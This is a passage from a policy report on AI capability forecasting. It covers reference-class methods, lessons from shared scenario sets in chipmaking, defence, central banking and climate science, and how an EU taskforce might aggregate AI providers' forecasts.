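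The probabilities in the table fall between 2020 and 2026 because the formula adds six more failures and no other evidence. This looks absurd to anyone who watched AI over those years because the prior does not yet include the evidence of progress. If someone thinks the progress since 2020 was 20 times more likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 than in one where it does not, the middle row's 2.6% rises to about 35%. Forecasters mostly disagree about the size of this factor, which reference classes cannot provide.

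The formula still helps answer the vague claim that AGI is too extraordinary to consider. Even though it ignores all recent progress, it gives a probability of a few per cent within ten years, far above the UK risk assessment's floor of 1 in 100,000 a year. A government could therefore justify some preparation before settling any argument about current models.

#### The argument over the "outside view"

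Davidson listed his classes and showed how the answer changed with each. Other people just say that "the outside view" favours long timelines. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, a 2021 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo complained that the phrase was being used for many different methods, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several opinions and dismissing ideas that sound like science fiction. Research on reference classes supports one of these methods, but people were using it to lend credibility to the others. He wanted them to drop the phrase and say which method they meant.

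One reply is that these methods all make a forecast less dependent on one person's detailed story. A long story can be persuasive even if one of its steps is wrong, so a listener may have good reason to distrust the conclusion before finding the faulty step. This is a sensible argument for caution, but it does not tell the listener how far to move the forecast. That depends on the method, and dismissing strange ideas has a much weaker record than comparing a forecast with finished projects.

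Kokotajlo's advice is clearly better for planning, because a colleague can check "these 36 projects took 51% longer at the median" and propose a different class, while nobody can check "the outside view says 2045". Kokotajlo meets his own standard when he uses the pace of *AI 2027*, since he states what he compared and how it changed his date, although he has only one case.

Forecasters can disagree about which reference class to use because AI resembles several things. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with the arrival of farming and industry, after which the world economy grew much faster. AI also resembles the ambitious research goals that Davidson studied, and ordinary software, which often takes years to change how firms work. Critics call this "reference class tennis", since each side can answer the other's example with one of its own. Flyvbjerg thought reference class forecasting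 was best suited to projects that are new to an organisation but use familiar technology, and he warned that good comparisons are harder to find when the technology itself is new.

Forecasters could compare the classes by using each to predict outcomes they can check within a year, such as software sales or the next benchmark results. A class that keeps failing would lose credibility. But Sarma and colleagues warn that accuracy on short, precise questions may not carry over to a distant and loosely defined event like AGI. A good record on next year's benchmarks is therefore a better reason to rely on a class when planning purchases or tests for the next year or two than when predicting an AGI date in the 2040s.

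#### When conditions change

Every correction assumes that the next forecast will go wrong in much the same way as earlier ones. This is reasonable for road building, which changes slowly, but it may not be for AI development. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Suppose a forecaster had used the earlier rate to predict that some work would take 12 months, then lengthened the forecast to 16 months because progress had run at 75% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted. If progress then became 1.9 times as fast, those 16 months of work would take about eight and a half, and the original forecast would have been closer than the corrected one.

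Eli Lifland made a similar correction by judgement. In 2025 his group's model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger version of the Automated Coder. He chose a median of 2030 because he suspected that the model had flaws he had not found. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November, he and his colleagues expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more advanced system, during 2027. His caution was reasonable and may yet prove right, but he had to choose the correction before there were any results to test it against.

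## What happened when other fields adopted shared scenarios

Lifland chose his correction by himself, and a colleague with the same data could have chosen a different one. Organisations that plan from a *shared forecast set*, a collection of forecasts or scenarios they all agree to use, at least start from the same numbers. Chipmakers, the US armed forces, central banks and climate scientists have tried this. Their experience is only an analogy for AI. None of them ran a comparison group without the shared set, so it is easier to see what went wrong than to measure what improved.

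| Shared set | Who makes it | Who has to use it | What it standardises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor roadmap, early 1990s to 2016 | Industry associations, with engineers from chipmakers and suppliers | Nobody, though suppliers had strong reasons to | Target dates for each generation of chip |
| US defence planning scenarios, since 2002 | Pentagon offices, with help from the armed services | The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps | Threats, and originally the plans and forces for meeting them |
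| Central-bank climate scenarios | A network of central banks and supervisors | Banks, if their supervisor puts the scenarios in a stress test | Climate policy, warming and their economic effects |
| Emissions pathways for climate research | An international committee of climate and energy modellers | Nobody, though most modelling groups run them | Greenhouse gas emissions and land use |

### The semiconductor roadmap

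A chipmaker that wants to make smaller transistors needs new lithography machines, chemicals, testing equipment and design software at about the same time, mostly from different companies. If ten suppliers each have a 90% chance of being ready in a given year, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all ten will be ready is only 35%. At 98% each, it rises to 82%. A common schedule helps because each supplier knows which year to aim for and can expect the others to aim for it too.

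In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. In the early 1990s the US Semiconductor Industry Association began turning the trend into a roadmap. Engineers worked out how small a chip's features should be over the next 15 years, then listed what each kind of equipment would have to achieve. They coloured a target red if nobody yet knew how to manufacture it, so researchers could see where a breakthrough was most needed. Associations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in the late 1990s.

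Companies soon treated the forecast as a target to beat. The 1994 edition predicted the 130-nanometre generation for 2004, nine years after the 350-nanometre one, but chipmakers were producing it by 2001. A company that kept to the published schedule could expect a rival to reach each generation first. The forecast therefore helped bring about the progress it described, and it proved too slow partly because companies believed it and tried to beat it. Nobody can say how large this effect was, because chips had already followed Moore's trend for more than 25 years before the first roadmap.

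A published date for an AI capability could have the same effect. This would be welcome if the date were for a safeguard, but harmful if it were for a dangerous capability that rival developers then rushed to reach.

The roadmap also spread mistakes. In 2001 its engineers projected that processors would run at nearly 29 gigahertz by 2016. The shared target had helped suppliers coordinate, but heat stopped the increase in the mid-2000s, and ordinary processors in 2016 ran at about 4 gigahertz. Chipmakers had to change direction together and began putting several processor cores on each chip.

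The associations published their last chip roadmap in 2016. By then only a handful of companies could afford to make the most advanced chips, and phone makers and data centres wanted different things from their chips, so a single schedule suited fewer companies. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, runs a broader successor.

### The Pentagon's planning scenarios

In the 1990s each US armed service used its own assumptions about future wars to work out what forces it needed, and the results tended to favour the forces it already preferred. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had no objective way to choose between buying more Navy ships and buying more Air Force fighters, so in 2002 the Pentagon introduced common scenarios, in a process later called Support for Strategic Analysis. This account comes from *Defense Strategy* (2019), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's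 auditor.

Three offices led the work. The policy office described a plausible threat and the aims of the American response. The Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer, added a plan of operations and the main forces. The Pentagon's cost and programme analysts then estimated the numbers and types of supporting units in a document called the Detailed View. The services had to begin their budget studies from this material, but each kept its own method of analysis.

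Complaints that the process was cumbersome came mainly from the offices that ran it. The services wanted enough detail to simulate whole campaigns, and participants wanted everyone to agree on that detail. One Detailed View took one to two years to build and approve. The cost analysts stopped making them in 2012, so some of the detail moved into the operations plans, which also became slower to produce. The Joint Staff withdrew in 2015. By September 2018 the library had no Detailed View for any threat, and service officials said many of the scenarios for the main threats no longer reflected what adversaries could do.

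All four services nevertheless told GAO they still needed the scenarios and plans for their budgets. Each service updated the plans itself, which made its studies more realistic but meant leaders could no longer compare studies across services. The policy office issued short updates to three scenarios in August 2018, after the services had finished the analysis for their next budget request.

The common assumptions also did little to encourage new ideas. The services helped write the material, and officials in the lead offices said the services had used this role to get their favoured forces included. The services also rarely tested assumptions that suited them. All four tended to assume their forces would be ready for a war, although GAO had reported in 2018 that rebuilding readiness would take four years or more. When senior leaders ordered such tests, the results were useful. For example,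 the Air Force compared different rates of buying F-35 fighters and found that it could reduce risk by holding the rate steady and spending the savings on munitions.

Much of this evidence comes from interviews with officials who had a stake in the argument. The Pentagon complained that parts of the review reflected particular offices' views, and said that the process had been poorly implemented but was not fundamentally unsound. RAND's *Capabilities for Joint Analysis in the Department of Defense* recommended replacing the process, partly because it accepted the services' existing programmes uncritically. Chris Dougherty, a former official who had tried to reform it, told reporters that he "never saw this process function", according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon calls for 'urgent change,' but lacks strategic analysis process*. War on the Rocks warned, however, that without a common process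 the services would probably go back to inventing questionable wars to justify their own programmes.

The Pentagon kept the scenarios but changed the rules for using them. In April 2021 it created an Analysis Working Group, which can independently assess the analysis that senior leaders receive. Under a February 2022 memo, analysts should include at least one case based on the common starting point, and leaders expect to see others that differ from it. Analysts must also offer several options, identify their main assumptions and test how the results change if a new technology performs better or worse than expected.

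GAO has marked its recommendations as implemented, which confirms that the Pentagon issued the instructions but not that it now makes better decisions about its forces. The memo also does not explicitly require anyone to keep the scenarios up to date, although outdated scenarios were among the old system's most obvious failures.

### Climate scenarios for central banks

Climate change can hurt a bank if floods damage the property behind its loans, or if a new carbon tax ruins its borrowers. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a voluntary group of 147 central banks and supervisors as of December 2025, publishes scenarios that combine both kinds of risk. NGFS (2025) says the scenarios are meant to provide "a consistent analytical basis" for assessing these risks.

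Suppose one bank reports possible climate losses of £2 billion and a similar bank reports £3 billion. If both used the same scenario, their supervisor can look for the cause in their loans or models, but if each invented its own, the second bank may just have assumed worse weather. Such comparisons work best within a single supervisor's test. According to Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios*, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Canada used the second edition of the NGFS scenarios, Singapore used the third, and Hong Kong and Japan used the fourth, which makes results harder to compare between countries that used different editions.

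To turn warming into lost income, the network needs a *damage function*, a formula that estimates how changes in the climate affect the economy. For its fifth edition, in November 2024, it took a new one from a study that Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz had published in the journal Nature that year. Their formula covered changes in rainfall and temperature swings as well as average temperature, and allowed the harm from a bad year to last. The projected losses in NGFS (2024) rose sharply:

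| Scenario | Loss of world output in 2050, fourth edition | Loss of world output in 2050, fifth edition |
|---|---|---|
| Net Zero 2050 (strong climate policy) | 2% | 7% |
| Current Policies | 5% | 15% |

The difference between the two scenarios grew from 3 percentage points to 8, so the new formula also made strong climate policy look much more valuable.

#### The retraction

The researchers retracted the study on 3 December 2025, as their employer, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, confirmed in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). They told Retraction Watch that they broadly agreed with the critics' objections, and they plan to submit a new version.

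One group of critics found faulty economic data for Uzbekistan, and removing that country changed the global result a great deal. Another critic objected that the study treated regions within a country as more independent than they are. Doing so makes an estimate look more certain than it is, as does treating correlated AI forecasts as independent.

After corrections, the paper's own estimate of the loss by 2050 fell only from 19% to 17%, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*. The institute also says that its own projections, which use different data, are of the same order of magnitude. This is somewhat reassuring about the central figure. But the second criticism was about the uncertainty around it, and a supervisor running a stress test cares at least as much about how bad the losses could plausibly get.

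Greg Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, thinks the method exaggerates the damage by adding up effects over too many years. In a passage that Pielke quotes in *Too Big to Fail*, Hopper cites a test of 800 plausible damage functions, with results that ranged from large economic gains to large losses, and asks why the network adopted the results of a single paper. Banks may prefer smaller estimates, but his question is a good one even if Kotz and colleagues are right.

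The network had put a warning on its website in August 2025, when Nature published the critiques. On the day of the retraction, NGFS (2025) told users to take the retraction into account and listed the results that did not depend on the study, including the short-term scenarios and most estimates of the effects of climate policy alone. The network promised a new method by the end of 2026 and said that an independent scientific committee would advise on future editions. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and frequent critic of climate scenarios, complained that the network should have corrected the formula instead of issuing a notice (Pielke, in *A Huge Retraction, the Usual Playbook, and Reason for Optimism*). The publications that NGFS listed between April and late October 2026 include no new long-term scenarios, so users appear to have had no replacement for the discredited estimate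 for most of a year.

#### Why a shared error is worse

Separate estimates would not necessarily have been more accurate, but some of their errors would have cancelled out. Suppose several banks each estimate the damage with a typical error of *σ*, and their estimates are worth *n* independent ones (the effective number from the formula for correlated AI forecasts). The typical error of their average is

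$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If 25 banks each make an estimate that is typically off by 5 percentage points, and their errors are unrelated, the average of the estimates is off by about 1 point. Some banks prepare too much and others too little. If all 25 use the same damage function, they share the same error, so the average is off by the full 5 points and every bank is wrong in the same direction.

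In practice, banks working separately would read much of the same research. If that gave their errors a correlation of 0.5, the average of the 25 estimates would be about as accurate as the average of two independent ones, and would still be off by about 3.6 points. Using a shared estimate therefore loses less diversity than it first seems to, and a supervisor may reasonably accept that loss to be able to compare banks. The supervisor could also reduce the loss by asking banks to run two or three damage functions from different research groups.

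### Emissions pathways

To simulate the future climate, modellers need to know how much greenhouse gas people will emit. A committee called ScenarioMIP gives them a small set of emissions pathways, because each simulation takes a lot of computing time. When many groups use the same pathways, scientists can see where the climate models themselves disagree, and researchers who study floods or crops can build on the results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, relies heavily on these simulations.

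The longest dispute has been about the highest pathway, called RCP8.5 in one generation of scenarios and SSP5-8.5 in the next. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Researchers and journalists often called this pathway "business as usual". *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead* (Pielke, 2026) quotes two senior American scientists, Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, who in 2021 defended the phrase as accurate for a world with no climate policies.

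But "business as usual" can also mean the future people should expect. By 2021 many governments had climate policies and renewable energy had become much cheaper, so a world without climate policy was no longer the expected one. The previous set's highest pathway leads to about 4.7°C of warming by 2100, while the new pathway based on today's policies leads to about 2.9°C. A city that used the first figure as its best forecast would plan for 1.8°C too much warming. It might still design a flood barrier for 4.7°C, but it should then describe that figure as a worst case.

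#### The newest set

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the set of climate scenarios that replaced the previous one in April 2026. It calls the emissions in the older SSP5-8.5 scenario implausible, because of the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions. The seven new pathways, named from "Very Low" to "High", lead to between 1.6°C and 3.3°C of warming by 2100, according to *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026). The new set also drops the old baselines, which assumed no climate policy. Its "Medium" pathway assumes that governments continue their current level of effort.

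*The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) reports that the committee warns users not to treat Medium as the most likely future, and describes High as the result of a deep departure from current trends. But the committee gives no probabilities for any pathway because, as Van Vuuren and colleagues explain, these would require judgements on which the research community does not agree. They say only that the extreme pathways are probably less likely than those in the middle. A planner who wants one expected future will probably pick Medium anyway, just as earlier users picked RCP8.5.

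Pielke welcomed the change but went further than the committee, writing that the old high pathways describe "impossible futures". Van Vuuren and colleagues define a plausible pathway as one with a non-negligible likelihood, so "implausible" means very unlikely, not impossible. Lower emissions could also have similar effects to those in the old high pathways if the climate is more sensitive than expected, or if warming land and oceans release more carbon, according to RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists. WCRP's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*, from the research programme that oversees the committee, says warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. Old studies of a very hot world therefore remain useful to someone preparing for a bad outcome, as long as nobody presents them as forecasts of what current policies will cause.

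*The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, from the conservative American think tank AEI, objected to an earlier draft because a small group had designed the pathways without any formal evaluation of their plausibility. The committee did consult widely, starting with a meeting in June 2023. It held public webinars, sent a draft to about 80 advisers, then opened later versions to wider review. But the reviewers were commenting on judgements that Van Vuuren and colleagues themselves call subjective, and nobody can score the pathways because they have no probabilities.

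Wide consultation was also slow, with nearly three years between the first meeting and publication. By July 2026, final calculations had lowered the High pathway's fossil-fuel emissions for the century by a fifth, from 4,349 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to 3,438 billion. The previous set had been even slower. Its emissions work began in 2015 and the main climate simulations finished in 2020, when five of the "future" years had already passed. Researchers studying the effects on people and ecosystems could start only after that, and many of their results came too late for the IPCC's report on the subject.

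### Conditions for a useful shared set

A shared set needs several scenarios. The chip industry had one schedule and no common plan for what to do if clock speeds stopped rising. Each scenario also needs a stated purpose that stays attached to it, such as "worst case for testing flood defences" or "current policies continue". Climate researchers always had several pathways, but many users treated the highest as a forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing AI scenarios as defence planners do, selecting those that are plausible, would have serious consequences and call for preparation that nobody has yet made. Such a scenario could be quite unlikely, so its users would need to know why it was included.

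The more detail a scenario set contains, the less often its makers can revise it. The Pentagon's most detailed documents took up to two years each, and soon no one was willing to produce them, while the policy office could update its short scenarios even when the rest of the process had collapsed. New climate pathways appear every six or seven years, which would be far too slow for AI, where the best-known forecasters changed their dates three times in 2026. The makers also need a way to correct serious mistakes between editions. If the central banks' network had published results from two damage functions in 2024, its users would have had another estimate to use when the retraction came.

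People who do not benefit from the answer should check a set of scenarios before anyone relies on it. The armed services helped to write the scenarios used to judge their own budgets, and the central banks' network announced its independent committee only after its formula had failed. Sarma and colleagues want AI forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, and other researchers to challenge the assumptions of influential models. One simple check is to leave out cases and see how much the answer changes, as De Reyck and colleagues suggested when they reviewed the British cost corrections. The same test on the Kotz study would have shown that its result depended on data from Uzbekistan.

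Finally, users need to be free to depart from the shared scenarios, because otherwise one bad estimate will affect all of them. They also need to explain their departures so that others can compare their plans. The Pentagon's 2022 rule is a sensible compromise. A bank could follow it by running the common scenario, then running its own with a different damage function and explaining the choice. Its supervisor could still compare it with other banks, and would also learn how much of its projected loss came from the shared damage function.

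## Whether AI developers and regulators could share one set of forecasts

The EU has taken the first steps towards a shared set of AI forecasts. Companies that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice may use "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers" to estimate how soon they will pass the highest systemic risk tier they have reached so far. A provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market, and an *aggregate forecast* combines the separate estimates of several forecasters or companies into one.

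The Code does not require anyone to organise such a forecast. In February 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, set up a Signatory Taskforce to help companies apply the Code consistently. The Office chairs the taskforce, and the Code had 29 signatories at the time, according to the newsletter issue *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

### The proposal for an industry estimate

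The taskforce discussed forecasting at its third meeting, on 27 March 2026. Under the proposal, signatories would answer a common set of questions twice a year, and their anonymised answers would be combined into a single estimate for the industry. Companies could use this estimate in their own risk assessments, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Research organisations also presented forecasting methods. The taskforce did not settle how often to ask the questions, or how taking part would affect a company's compliance with the Code.

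Compliance matters because a company might prefer citing the industry's aggregate figure to working out its own. If companies did this, the Office would receive the same number many times, and the next aggregate would mostly repeat the last one.

The taskforce met again on 17 July, when it discussed copyright and the monitoring of models after release and heard an update on continuing work under the Code. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports no decision about forecasts. In November, the AI Board, which brings together the member states' representatives, took stock of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. The European Commission's summary, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), reports no decision about forecasts either. Companies may have started answering questions in private, but the AI Office does not appear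 to have published an industry estimate.

### What five answers add up to

Suppose five providers each estimate the chance that one of their own models will reach the next tier within a year. They answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The taskforce could combine these estimates in several ways.

The median is 20% and the mean is 31%. Forecasters also use the geometric mean of odds, where the odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). They multiply the five odds, take the fifth root and turn the result back into a probability:

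$$o = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{5}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.33, \qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o} \approx 25\%$$

Each provider was asked about its own models, so the five forecasts are about different events. The median is the forecast of the provider in the middle, and the mean is the expected share of providers that will reach the tier (about one and a half of the five). The median, mean and geometric mean are all reasonable ways to combine several opinions about one event, but the geometric mean has no clear meaning for five separate events.

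A regulator mainly needs to know the chance that at least one provider gets there. If the providers' chances are independent, it is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{5}(1-p_i) = 1 - 0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.60 \times 0.20 \approx 92\%$$

The chance that at least one provider succeeds cannot be below 80%, because the most confident provider alone has an 80% chance. If the providers' chances were independent, the figure would be 92%. But AI developers use similar chips and methods, and research advances spread between them, so their successes probably tend to coincide, which would put the figure between 80% and 92%. It could exceed 92% if one provider's success made another's less likely, for example because they were competing for the same scarce compute.

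One dangerous model is enough to cause harm, even if the other four providers are years behind. A thief needs to steal only one set of weights. Breeden thought banks might have four to eight months to fix their software, and that period also starts with the first closed model that can find the weaknesses.

The difference is large even over six months. If the chance of success stays constant through the year, the middle provider has about an 11% chance of reaching the tier in the first half, and the leading provider has a 55% chance. The chance that at least one of the five reaches it is 71% if they are independent. An official who saw only the median could reasonably postpone an inspection until the following year, when the model would probably already exist.

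#### What anonymity hides

The average gives very little information about the leading provider. A mean of 31% could come from five providers that each answered 31% and all depend on the same breakthrough, in which case the chance that at least one succeeds is also 31%. It could also come from one provider at 99% and four at 14%. A regulator who saw only the mean could not tell a moderate risk from a near certainty.

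Adding small providers makes this worse. If five more companies joined the survey and each answered 1%, the median would fall from 20% to 3%, while the chance that at least one provider reached the tier would stay at about 92%. The taskforce's result would make the danger appear to have fallen, although nothing had changed at the leading company.

The taskforce could publish all the answers without naming the companies. Anyone could then see that the answers range from 80% to 92%, but would not know which company to watch. An inspector who wants to check the leading provider's security would have to visit all five or guess.

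The AI Office should be in a better position, because signatories have to give it their unredacted frameworks, which include their own estimates. It can also formally request information from a named provider. It first did so on 29 August 2026, when it asked some developers about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. These requests are legally binding, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), and the Commission can fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office could presumably use such a request to ask a signatory to explain its forecast, but a developer that has not signed the Code may never have made one.

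Anonymity is therefore a bigger problem for people outside the AI Office. A bank, a power company or another country's government would see only the industry estimate, and would prepare too slowly if that estimate was a median. The Office could use the named answers to calculate the chance that at least one provider reaches the tier, then publish a broad range such as "above 75%".

### Combining forecasts of the same event

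The usual ways of combining forecasts are useful when everyone answers the same question, such as "Will any company have a model at this tier within a year?" Suppose the five answers are again 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. This time 20%, 25% and 31% are all estimates of the same probability, and the choice among them depends on how much weight to give the extreme answers.

One careless or dishonest answer has little effect on the median. But the median would still be 20% if the highest answer were 21%, so it may not reflect the view of the one respondent who knows something important. The mean depends on every answer, but differences between small probabilities barely change it. If the lowest answer fell from 5% to 0.1%, the mean would fall from 31% to 30%, although that respondent would now think the event about 50 times less likely.

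The geometric mean of odds would fall from 25% to 13%. With this method, a respondent's change from 5% to 0.1% has a substantial effect on the result, which is appropriate if they have good evidence but not if they just typed a small number. A single answer of 0% would make the estimate zero, so whoever runs the survey would have to set a minimum above zero.

The geometric mean of the odds also handles new evidence more consistently than the mean probability does. Suppose a test result is twice as likely if some company reaches the tier as if none does. Every respondent should then double their odds, and the geometric mean of the odds doubles too. The mean probability rises from 31% to about 41%, which multiplies its odds by only 1.6, less than the doubling each respondent made.

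A 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues tested ways of combining forecasts, using 69 geopolitical events and more than 1,300 forecasters. Combining the forecasters' odds and then moving the result further from 50% gave better results than common alternatives. The extra step makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If five people each have a separate reason to think an event likely, someone who knew all five reasons would be more confident than any of them.

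Averaging works best when no respondent knows much more than the rest. AI companies differ from those forecasters because one company may have the decisive evidence. Suppose the leading provider is training a model that it expects to reach the tier, and answers 85%. The other four have not seen the model and answer 30%. The median is 30% and the mean is 41%, but a regulator who knew the reason for the 85% would probably ignore both.

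The taskforce could deal with this by asking each provider two questions, one about its own models and one about the whole industry. A provider that gives itself an 80% chance must give the industry at least 80%, so comparing the two answers can also reveal mistakes. The industry answers are worth combining, but the answers about each provider's own models should be kept separate, labelled with the company's name, and held by someone the companies trust.

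### Why a common set is hard to build

#### Different tiers

Each company defines its own tiers, so a leading developer may be forecasting its fourth cyber tier while a slower one forecasts its second. In the five-company example, the company that answered 80% could be the furthest behind, about to reach a level the others passed a year ago. Combining such answers would be a mistake because the result, even the 92%, would be meaningless.

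Common questions would solve this if they described a level of ability instead of using the word "tier". The taskforce could ask when a model will succeed half the time on security challenges that take a median human expert 40 hours. The companies would also have to agree on how to test it. If one company counts a success rate of 50% and another requires 80%, and models manage 80% only on challenges a quarter as long, the two companies could have identical models and still give dates two doublings apart. That gap would be eight months if the length of challenge that models can solve doubles every four months.

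Questions about biological and loss-of-control risks are harder to standardise, since each company can interpret "significant help" for a novice differently. Anthropic found it hard to tell whether its own models had crossed such a threshold, so a survey of several companies is unlikely to do better until the tests improve.

#### Secrets and competition law

A forecast that gives dates can reveal when a company will finish a training run, or how well an unreleased model is performing. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information it receives from companies. But a shared forecast is useful to competitors only if it gives them some information.

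With only five providers in the survey, each may be able to work out more about its rivals' answers than the survey was meant to reveal. Suppose the taskforce publishes only the mean, and it rises from 31% to 43% between two rounds. A provider that has not changed its own answer knows that the other four have risen by a combined 60 percentage points. If one rival has just opened an enormous data centre, the provider can easily guess that most of the increase came from that rival.

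EU competition law restricts exchanges of sensitive information between rivals, particularly about future prices and output. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, sharing data raises less concern if a third party has aggregated it so that nobody can identify a company. Asking companies what AI will be able to do is quite different from asking about their prices, but if the answers revealed when each company planned to release its next model, rivals could time their releases to avoid competing.

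Forecasts are awkward for antitrust law, as an old American rule shows. Until 2023 the US antitrust authorities protected certain surveys of prices and wages, originally in health care. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute, with none accounting for more than a quarter of any figure. The five invented providers could just meet the minimum. But a capability forecast is most useful when it is new, and a three-month delay would use up half the time until the next round.

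Competitors might also speed up in response to an aggregate forecast. At its July meeting, the taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company change its safety approach if a competitor releases a more capable and possibly unsafe model. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) adds that pointing to the competition is not enough.

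If the industry estimate were high, a company would be tempted to use such a clause early, arguing that a competitor was about to reach the tier anyway. The Office could prevent this by ruling that a forecast is never evidence of what a competitor has released. A low estimate might make companies more careful. Anthropic's duty to delay a highly capable model depends on clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and a low estimate from all its competitors would be better evidence than Anthropic has now.

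#### Answers that serve the company

A provider that expects to reach a dangerous tier soon may not want to tell its regulator, because reporting an 80% chance could lead the regulator to ask whether its safeguards are ready. Another provider may exaggerate its forecast to impress investors, or to encourage rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Publishing forecasts anonymously gives providers less reason to mislead the public but makes it harder to catch any that do.

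If the leading provider falsely answered 20% instead of 80%, the median would still be 20%. Statisticians like the median because one false answer cannot move it far, but here the false answer comes from the company that matters most. The mean would fall from 31% to 19%. The calculated chance that at least one provider reaches the tier is the most useful figure to a regulator, but it is also the easiest for the leading company to distort, and it would fall from 92% to 67%.

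Forecasting tournaments encourage honesty by scoring answers. One common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A provider that believes its chance is 80% expects a score of

$$0.8 \times (1-0.8)^2 + 0.2 \times (0-0.8)^2 = 0.16$$

if it answers truthfully. If it answers 20%, it expects 0.52. Over many questions, a company that misreports its beliefs should therefore get a noticeably worse score.

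Scoring forecasts works less well for AI companies, because a bad score matters much less to them than a regulator's attention. They can also influence the result. A company that has forecast a 20% chance of its model reaching a capability tier can delay the test that would show it has done so, or define the tier so that the model falls just short. If five providers each answer one such question a year, collecting 20 results takes at least four years, and most of the models involved will be obsolete by then.

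Fines are a stronger incentive, but honest forecasts are often wrong, so an error doesn't prove that a company lied. The Commission would have to show that the company reported a probability of 20% while believing it was 80%, perhaps by finding a different number in its internal plans. The Code also treats what companies submit about future developments as subject to change. This protects honest companies whose plans change, but a dishonest company could also claim that its plans had changed.

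Checking the facts behind a forecast is more promising. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil-society groups, with several researchers and members of the European Parliament, complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute use and test results. An inspector cannot verify a forecast of 20%, but can check how much compute the company has, how its latest model performed and whether 20% is plausible given those facts.

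#### Errors in common

Even honest companies with identical definitions may all be wrong in the same direction, because many of them follow the same research and benchmarks. METR's time horizons already appear in the AI Futures Project's work, RAND's review and the Bank of England's speech, so much of the apparent agreement among the three forecasts may come from METR's set of tasks.

If all five providers underestimate progress as much as the experts who forecast the programming benchmark, whose odds were too low by a factor of three, then tripling the providers' odds would correct their answers to about 14%, 25%, 43%, 67% and 92%. The median would rise from 20% to 43%. Surveying another hundred people who made the same mistake would not correct the median.

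A survey can reduce this problem by asking for reasons as well as numbers. If four of the five providers say that their estimates depend mainly on METR's trend, readers can treat those four estimates as little more than one opinion. The Code already requires companies to justify their own estimates, so giving reasons would add little work. It would also be wise to include at least one estimate that does not depend on the most popular benchmark, given the central banks' trouble with a single damage function.

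#### Twice a year

A survey every March and September would have been too slow in 2026. OpenAI warned about GPT-6 Astra in August, so if the March round had missed the possibility of a Critical model at OpenAI, the September round would have come too late to correct it. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic and the AI Futures Project's latest revision both came out after September, so neither would affect the industry's estimate until March 2027.

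In the invented case, running the survey quarterly instead of every six months would cut the leading provider's chance of reaching the tier before the next survey from 55% to 33%. But companies would have to prepare twice as many answers, and Anthropic gave up quarterly safety testing because it left too little time for thorough work.

It would be better to keep the six-monthly survey and require an extra answer whenever something important changes. A provider could have to report within two weeks if its odds of reaching a tier within a year have doubled since the last round. A company that had answered 20% would then report again when its estimate reached 33%. Most companies would have nothing to add in most months, and the AI Office would hear quickly from any that did.

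### Forecasts from outside the companies

Developers and regulators could also plan from forecasts that the developers do not control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio, has the widest official backing of any publication on the subject, with support from over 30 countries and international organisations. More than 100 specialists contributed. Its writers have editorial independence and do not recommend policies, according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins. For its account of the future, the report uses new work from the Forecasting Research Institute and from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

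The OECD describes four ways AI could develop by 2030. Progress may stall, leaving systems that are useful but unreliable, or slow down, producing better assistants that still need close supervision. If recent progress continues, AI will handle long professional tasks on a computer with only general direction from people. If it accelerates, AI will match or exceed people at most or all kinds of mental work. The OECD considers all four plausible and does not rank them by probability.

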